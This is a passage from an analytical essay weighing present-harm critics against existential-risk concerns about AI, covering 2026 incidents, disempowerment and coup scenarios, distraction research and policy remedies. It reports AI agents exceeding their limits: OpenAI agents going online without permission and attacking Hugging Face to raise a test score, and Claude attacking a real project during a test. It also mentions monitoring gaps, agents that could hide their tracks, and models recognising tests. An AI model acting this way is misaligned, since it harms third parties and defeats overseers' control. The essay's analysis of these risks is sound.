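Critics who blame poor security are talking about the share of attempts that safeguards miss. If that share is high, misaligned agents are more dangerous. The negligence argument therefore gives critics a reason to put security work ahead of alignment research, but not to think the agents are harmless. The formula also understates how much the risk can vary, because it treats attempts as independent. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others.

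More capable agents could also get past more safeguards. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was routine but the models were more capable than before. In the same article, Stephen Casper of Harvard criticized OpenAI for judging each of an agent's actions separately. He thinks monitoring the whole sequence of actions should be standard.

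Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that these agents couldn't be controlled. That's fair, since OpenAI eventually shut them down. But these agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, and Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, worries that later groups of agents could hide their tracks better. Futrelle quotes her as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". It's hard to know how to interpret that number. The agents' behavior steered toward a better test score, and the published accounts don't show them trying to gain lasting power over anyone.

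Poor security explains the British test less well. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off safeguards against cyberattacks, which let Claude attack a real project. Those settings don't explain why Claude did so, or why telling it that the victim was real made no difference. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. They also more often said somebody was testing them, so they may have become safer or just better at recognizing tests.

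Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, separates real safety concerns from extinction claims that she considers unsubstantiated. She points to the established standards and methods of risk assessment. She has a point, since the incidents don't support a forecast of extinction. But engineers in that field also study disasters that have never happened. They estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown from the ways pumps, valves and operators can fail together. Using their methods on AI would mean including misalignment and studying how it could combine with weak safeguards.

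### How Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their position in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they now write that AI control is "not a solved problem", and that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in learning how.

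They also acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The first mistake matters most for present-harm critics because it came from trusting companies that these critics had always said not to trust.

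They kept much of the original view. They still regard the incidents as mainly about security, and would rather defend against specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, than treat every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe. They note that the agents' behavior became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. They think this supports their expectation that AI's dangers will appear gradually, leaving time to respond.

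Narayanan and Kapoor give little support to anyone who thinks misalignment deserves almost no attention. They want more research, usable tools and changes inside companies to prevent loss-of-control incidents. A critic could cite them against putting alignment research first, because they expect the next dollar to do more good in control research. But control research also addresses misalignment, since there would be much less reason to restrict and monitor agents if they all reliably did what their developers intended.

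### Whether corporations are the real misaligned agents

Some critics accept the idea of a misaligned agent but say that people have been living with such agents for centuries. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the AI of doomsday stories, which pursues one goal at any cost, to the companies whose founders tell those stories. Garrison Lovely's friends said much the same of capitalism. The argument goes:

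1. A misaligned agent pursues a goal that conflicts with people's welfare and resists correction.
2. Corporations pursue profit, sometimes harm people to get it, and lobby against rules that would stop them.
3. So the misaligned agents already exist, and society should deal with them first.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, makes a related complaint about conferences on AI risk. He writes that people there call for laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid discussing how AI companies might control society. He also considers AI "hopelessly stupid", so he can still use the argument from weak AI, but his complaint doesn't depend on it.

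The comparison does explain how an organization can do things that few of its members would choose to do alone. But a corporation has no mind of its own, so critics who call it misaligned have accepted that something can pursue harmful goals without understanding or wanting anything. They can no longer dismiss misaligned AI by arguing that language models don't understand words.

Unlike a misaligned AI, though, a corporation consists of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, as Jacob Coxon did. It also needs workers and customers, which gives people outside the boardroom some power over it. If a company replaces most of its staff with AI, it will have fewer employees who can refuse. So the comparison doesn't make misaligned AI less worrying. A company that already neglects people's welfare would be a bad one to trust with training an AI, and a worse one if nobody inside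 it could object.

### How people could lose power without misaligned AI

The arguments about corporate power and work can also point to an existential risk, since permanently losing control over humanity's future counts as one. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI will gradually, and perhaps irreversibly, corrode democracy if it works as intended. He thinks this danger deserves more attention because it requires neither a malfunction nor a villain. Four longer works explain how something like this could happen.

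#### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and consent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) starts from the observation that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. These needs give people influence even when they never vote or protest.

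AI could remove the needs one at a time. In the simple wage model, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 1% as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40% to 99%. If the government taxes all income at the same rate, workers' share of tax revenue falls by the same amount. An epidemic that kept half of workers at home would have cut tax revenue sharply before this change but would barely reduce it afterward.

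The losses could also reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of the money can buy political influence and use it to get rules that favor more automation. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, it can shape what people think of those rules. Any company or country that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, because humans are slower than AI. Eventually even the owners might be unable to direct the AI systems that run their businesses.

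All of this could happen with every AI system doing exactly what its owner asked, even if no one wanted the combined result. The argument is weakest where it moves from people losing their economic value to people losing their political power. Pensioners and children do little paid work, but most democracies spend heavily on them, because pensioners vote and other voters love their children. So people would also have to lose the vote, or their votes would have to stop mattering. Kulveit and colleagues argue that votes could stop mattering, but their account of politics is harder to test than their account of work.

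#### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. A government that gets its income from oil needs its citizens' taxes less, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace workers to have the same effect on any company or government that gets its income from AI.

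They expect employers to stop hiring for junior jobs first and then automate increasingly senior ones, which they call "pyramid replacement". The fall in hiring of young American office workers fits the first stage, but it doesn't show that the later stages will follow.

This mechanism needs AI that does what its owners want, because an AI that kept the profits for its own ends wouldn't make its owners rich. It also isn't inevitable, since Norway had built a strong democracy before it found oil, and used the money for the public. On this view, the outcome depends largely on the quality of a country's institutions when AI starts to replace its workers, which is a good argument for improving them early.

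#### AI-enabled coups

In the slow accounts, people have time to resist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster threat. A person who wants to seize a country has always needed help from soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI that can do their work would remove this protection.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does the work of 990 of them, the plot needs only ten people, and the chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators influence each other and can survive a few refusals, so the actual difference would be smaller, but needing fewer people would still make the plot more likely to succeed. Fully autonomous weapons, one of the two uses that Anthropic refused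 to allow the Pentagon, would take away soldiers' chance to refuse.

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. A head of state or a chief executive could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. Somebody could secretly build such loyalty into systems that other people use. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself.

Misalignment matters most when a model is secretly loyal to one person, such as an executive. The model does what the executive intended, but not what its users or most of its developers intended. Researchers who learn to find hidden goals in models could also detect this loyalty, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident in training. But if alignment just means obeying the person in charge, a perfectly aligned, openly loyal AI would help that person stage a coup. Preventing this requires models that refuse some orders, and people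 other than the one in charge who have the power to inspect the models.

#### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable AI ends or takes over civilization in one sudden event. In an accumulative one, smaller harms weaken society over many years until it can't survive a shock it could once have absorbed. In her example, manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems, economic instability and rights violations gradually reduce people's trust and their ability to cooperate.

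If a country lost power across half its territory, the blackout could cause only a few bad weeks if people believed official instructions and shared generators. The same blackout could cause a collapse if fake messages had led people to believe nothing, and many had lost their jobs and blamed the government.

The accumulation of present harms is the most direct route from those harms to existential risk, and it doesn't require misaligned AI. But harms don't always accumulate, because people also repair damage. Societies have recovered from wars and epidemics that did far more damage than biased software has. To show that the risk is existential, a critic would have to explain why the harms grow faster than people can repair them and why the resulting collapse would be permanent.

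| | How people lose power | Who gains it | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing them | Owners at first, perhaps nobody later | No, but misalignment would make it worse |
| Intelligence curse | Companies and governments stop investing in them | Whoever earns money from AI | No |
| AI-enabled coup | AI replaces the people who could refuse | A small group | Not usually, but secret loyalty is a kind of misalignment |
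| Accumulative risk | Many harms weaken society until a shock breaks it | Possibly nobody | No |

### Accepting existential risk but ranking misalignment low

Critics who expect AI to replace most workers accept that it will plan and act for long periods without supervision. If they also think the resulting loss of power could be severe and permanent, they accept an existential risk from AI, even if they call it something else. Neither view implies that AI systems will develop harmful goals of their own. So a critic can consistently accept existential risk and still think misalignment is a much smaller risk than human misuse, for example by putting the chance of a human power grab at 10% and the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 0.5%.

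Misalignment risk is connected to the risks of gradual disempowerment and a coup. Gradual disempowerment happens because institutions hand their decisions to AI and people lose the ability to take them back. A misaligned system could do much more damage in that world than in one where people still run the power stations, the courts and the army. A coup could have a similar effect, since plotters in a hurry might put AI in charge of weapons without testing it properly. A critic who predicts either outcome has to raise their estimate of misalignment risk too, or explain why AI with so much power would still do what people intended.

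A critic who expects AI to remain an assistant, with people checking its work and controlling its access, can accept that AI is capable and still keep a low estimate of misalignment risk. But that critic should also expect more people to keep their jobs and bargaining power. A critic who expects people to lose both needs another reason for the low estimate, such as evidence that alignment is turning out to be easy. The incidents of 2026 don't provide that evidence.

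## Competition for public attention and for laws

A critic who accepts that misaligned AI poses some risk can still wish people would talk about it less. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so warnings of extinction might use up the attention that present harms need. Critics have made this distraction argument often since 2023. It is a claim about cause and effect, which means that people can check it step by step:

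1. Warnings about extinction make people worry more about extinction.
2. People then worry less about present harms.
3. Funders and legislators follow the public's worries, so present harms get less money and fewer laws.

Distraction could also happen without people caring less about present harms. A legislator may care about biased hiring software as much as ever and still postpone a bill on it because a hearing on runaway AI has taken the only free week. So evidence about public concern can't fully show what happens to laws.

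### What extinction headlines do to readers

The best evidence on the first two steps comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterward.

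Most participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

In Study 1, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In Study 2, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In Study 3, they rated all three. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

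| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. Even if headlines had no effect, three or four of the 69 tests would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

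The first row supports the first step of the argument, but the other rows give very little support to the second. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't reappear in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the extinction headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

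In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The word "automatically" seems right, because the experiments don't rule out a trade-off under other conditions. Participants could rate both problems nine out of ten, so they didn't have to choose between them. They read five headlines in one sitting, not months of news coverage. They also answered two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, when extinction was easier to dismiss.

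Legislators differ from these participants in more important ways, since they have to choose which bills to debate and they hear from lobbyists, donors and party leaders as well as from the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effect on funding and regulators an open question. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

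### What happened to funding and laws

Swoboda and colleagues looked beyond surveys for evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms, and found little. They cite data from 2023, when extinction warnings first received wide news coverage. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or rose that year, and organizations working on those harms kept receiving grants. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for such work. One of the seven co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but critics can easily check most of this evidence.

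Trends in public attention to present AI harms are hard to interpret because ChatGPT made all AI topics more popular at about the same time. Present harms could have gained attention while receiving a smaller share of it. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 articles a month on AI, 60 of them about present harms, and now runs 300, with 90 about present harms. Coverage of present harms has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 60% to 30%. Readers who want to know about hiring software are better off, because they can ignore the other articles. The share matters more for a legislative committee, because it can't triple its hearings when interest triples.

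Legislatures have little time even without this competition. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

The laws of that period don't fit the distraction argument well. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. These cases don't show what politicians would have done without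 the warnings, and Newsom might have signed more bills on present harms if nobody had asked him to consider catastrophe.

A more recent case in New York is closer to what critics fear. On October 5, 2026, City Council Speaker Julie Menin took the rare step of having the whole council meet as a single committee, after AI researchers and executives warned that their technology could kill everyone. The New York City branch of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA) organized a protest. In its announcement, *Rally* (2026), the branch complained that the agenda contained "a slate of new vague AI bills", although the council already had bills that would protect people from "real harms, right now".

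This is one side's account, and the council could still pass the older bills. But it shows how a legislature might be distracted from present harms without anybody caring less about them. The hearing also gave critics something they wanted, since the council expected Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to answer questions in public. By the DSA's account, only Meta sent somebody without the threat of a subpoena.

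Worries about AI's present harms and its future risks may be substitutes, with each drawing attention away from the other, or complements, with each increasing attention to the other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that one should generally assume that claims of distraction are false, while admitting that it sometimes happens. The evidence supports this for public opinion, but the post seems too confident about legislatures, where the two worries can both compete with and reinforce each other in the same hearing.

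Even Swoboda and colleagues accept some trade-offs. A developer worried about bias might spend its money on removing prejudice from the training data, which may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. Their general conclusion that fears of distraction are probably overstated still seems reasonable. Critics can make a narrower complaint about particular budgets and agendas, but they would have to support it case by case.

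### Who gains from the warnings

Critics also suspect that the warnings help the companies that issue them. That suspicion grew after September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. In a Twitter thread that Marcus quotes, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by 2030. He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

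Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the thread had 173 million views by late September. Dario Amodei then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on AI companies to coordinate to slow progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to set the pace. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the same idea in July.

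Richard Seymour called the warnings a sales pitch, but he wrote in Jacobin that people like Coxon probably believe what they say. He argued that this belief encourages them to build AI, because if AI might kill everyone, conscientious people must develop it before reckless people do, and they will need a great deal of money. Marcus thinks a decade of such warnings has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time.

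Talk of extinction may have helped sell AI to investors, but the evidence for this is thin. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as such talk spread. Swoboda and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened other people. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026. A few days of share prices can't prove much, but they should have risen if the warnings were a successful sales pitch.

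Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were starting to oppose data centers and AI in classrooms. Coxon's resignation explains the timing at least as well. Executives who hoped to make people less hostile to AI would also have been unlikely to tell them that it might kill their children.

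Timnit Gebru told Democracy Now! that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", where an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself. Speaking just after AI executives had signed the voluntary safety standards, she accused tech leaders of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws.

#### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander calls all such stories "clearly false" and makes three arguments. Experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. Company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. And the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots.

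His evidence about sincerity is strong. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk of superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist yet, and he didn't work in technology. By 2017 he was at OpenAI and worried that developers would race each other and neglect safety. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI labs form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how to raise more money.

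People who left the companies also risked losing money to give their warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is a good reply to the claim that the fear is fake. It is a weaker reply to Seymour and Marcus, who accept that many of the people sounding the alarm are sincere. It is also an incomplete reply to Gebru, because "regulatory capture" can mean two things. Alexander describes a plot to have the government trust a few big companies with AI and ban everyone else. Gebru describes companies using voluntary promises to avoid binding rules. A voluntary standard can't ban a competitor, so evidence against the first kind of capture doesn't count against the second. An executive can also sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules that suit their company.

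Examining each rule is therefore more useful than examining each executive's motives. Suppose a safety license costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $20 million. The rule would protect the large company from competition even if nobody intended it to. A rule that applied only to developers who spend more than $1 billion on training wouldn't burden the start-up and would still cover the models most likely to escape control.

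#### The campaign against safety advocates

Parts of the AI industry were also promoting the opposite message. Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets that attacked people who warn about AI, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some tweets applied the label "doomer cult" to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or criticized METR. Each line of attack became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

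Johnston traced much of this to overlapping groups of accounts linked to the industry or the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group affiliated with the industry. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston's method is better at showing who spread the attacks than whether anybody coordinated them. He searched for hostile tweets, so he was bound to find them, and a famous resignation would make critics of all kinds post more. Some of the busiest accounts had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too.

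Still, his findings count against treating existential risk as the industry's message, because companies and investors want different things. Amodei asked for a slowdown while other people with money in AI campaigned against regulation. One of the nine arguments against regulation was that existing liability laws make new rules unnecessary. Gebru also wants companies to answer to existing laws, but she accuses them of trying to escape those laws.

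### Remedies that serve both priorities

Some laws would help with both problems, so their supporters don't need to agree on which comes first.

| Remedy | Effect on present harms | Effect on misalignment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies compensate people whom their software wrongly harms | Developers pay for attacks by their agents | No company could pay for a catastrophe |
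| Incident reporting | Regulators learn about wrongful arrests and rejections | Regulators learn about agents that escape their limits | Reports don't help unless somebody acts on them |
| Outside audits | Auditors look for bias in decisions | Auditors check whether agents work around restrictions | The two audits need different tests and experts |
| Limits on data centers | Neighbors avoid higher bills and pollution | Developers have less computing power for training | Companies can build somewhere else |

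A law requiring incident reports might have helped in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days that its agents were going online without permission, a regulator would have known six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The same regulator could collect reports of wrongful arrests involving face recognition. It would need the power to stop a test or suspend a product, since OpenAI's own staff saw the early warnings and carried on.

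Liability works better for present harms than for catastrophes. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so a disaster that costs $25 trillion threatens it no more than one that costs $500 billion. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Liability and audits might therefore satisfy someone worried mainly about biased decisions, but someone worried mainly about misalignment would want liability and rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

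A moratorium on data centers in one state can protect its residents from higher electricity bills, but it won't slow frontier AI if the developer builds in another state. A national limit would do more to address misalignment, though it would also delay useful applications.

### How antitrust law conflicts with a slowdown

Critics of corporate power want AI companies to compete. A coordinated slowdown would require them to stop competing in one respect, and antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

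Suppose five developers agree to release no stronger models for six months. Someone who fears misalignment sees six extra months for research on controlling AI, while a critic of corporate power sees a cartel. The developers no longer have to cut prices to keep up with each other's new models, and their safety meetings let them discuss customers. If competition would have cut their customers' total bill over those months from $50 billion to $40 billion, the agreement costs customers $10 billion, even if the executives are sincere about safety.

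Breaking up the companies could make a slowdown harder to maintain, because agreements are usually harder to keep with more parties. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping to the slowdown. The chance that all five keep to it is about 77% (0.95^5). If regulators split each company into three, and each of the fifteen new developers has the same 95% chance, the figure falls to 46%. Real developers would watch each other, and one that cheated might cause the rest to give up, so the exact figures don't mean much.

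The slowdown also has to include developers outside the agreement. In early December, China's best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models. If its developer kept up the same pace while American companies paused for six months, it would take the lead. The developer might slow down too if it relies on copying American models, but nobody should plan on that.

A legislature could remove much of the conflict by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a public law aren't making a private deal. The law could cap the computing power for any one training run, let inspectors check the data centers, and forbid developers to discuss prices or customers with each other. It could also expire after six months unless the legislature renewed it, since a permanent cap might protect whichever companies were ahead when it began. To cover foreign developers, governments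 would need a treaty with similar inspections.

Legislators could reduce corporate power during the slowdown by forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes in AI developers. That would weaken the cloud companies' hold on the industry without increasing the number of competing developers. So antitrust and a slowdown conflict less if regulators separate different kinds of business than if they split one developer into several.

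Somebody would still have to choose the limit, and critics who expect the industry to capture regulators won't want to leave that choice to a government agency that companies lobby. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI labs and national governments. This would make capture harder, but an assembly without government backing couldn't inspect a data center or fine a company.

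Even a well-designed law would leave part of the disagreement unresolved. People who mainly fear corporate power would want many developers, so that no single one has much influence, while those who mainly fear misalignment would probably prefer a few that inspectors can watch closely.

Open-weight models raise a similar conflict. Many critics of corporate power like them because they make customers less dependent on any one supplier. But once a developer publishes the weights, it can't take them back, monitor their use or stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Limits on access avoid this by leaving control with the developers. One compromise is to publish a model only after outside testers have examined it and others have had time to prepare defenses. This helps customers who can manage with an older model more than it helps small companies trying to compete at the frontier.

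### Where the two campaigns joined forces

The public seems willing to support action on both problems. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published on October 8, found that 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Johnston cites polling that suggests the issue's importance to voters rose more in one week of September than it had over the past year.

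A legislator can't learn from these figures which problem voters want solved first. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about their job, their children's homework or human extinction. Someone very concerned about extinction may be even more concerned about surveillance.

Experts' top concerns include those of both present-harm critics and safety researchers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had picked at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities, a common concern of safety researchers, tied for fourth with 21.6%.

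Campaigners from both sides had started working together by March 2026. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against existential risk. The Future of Life Institute then held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on September 15, with speakers including the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) describes their aim as getting Congress to work faster on limiting AI's impact.

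Sanders went furthest in combining the two priorities. That month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which hasn't become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

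The bill is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction mainly helps the industry, because the bill would stop the industry's most ambitious work. It also shows that politicians who distrust large companies can take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. But a pause on stronger models wouldn't correct the hiring software that employers already use. The new department could regulate that software only if Congress gave it the authority and the staff.

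The alliance had limits. On October 19, the AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, held a People's AI Assembly in New York. Speakers included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan and the writers Naomi Klein, Karen Hao and Arundhati Roy. Roy later called AI "capitalism's final destination". The AI Now Institute's summaries of the event focus on data centers and corporate accountability, and don't mention misalignment.

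A week later, the institute said one of its directors, Kate Brennan, had steered a discussion among experts away from "abstract risk" and toward harms caused by companies "willing to gamble with our lives and our economy". Coxon had also accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, but he was referring to the risk of human extinction.

The two sides could still support some of the same laws. At the People's AI Assembly, Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers. Pause AI could support the expansion because it would limit the computing power available for training, and a union could support it because it would give the city more power over the companies.
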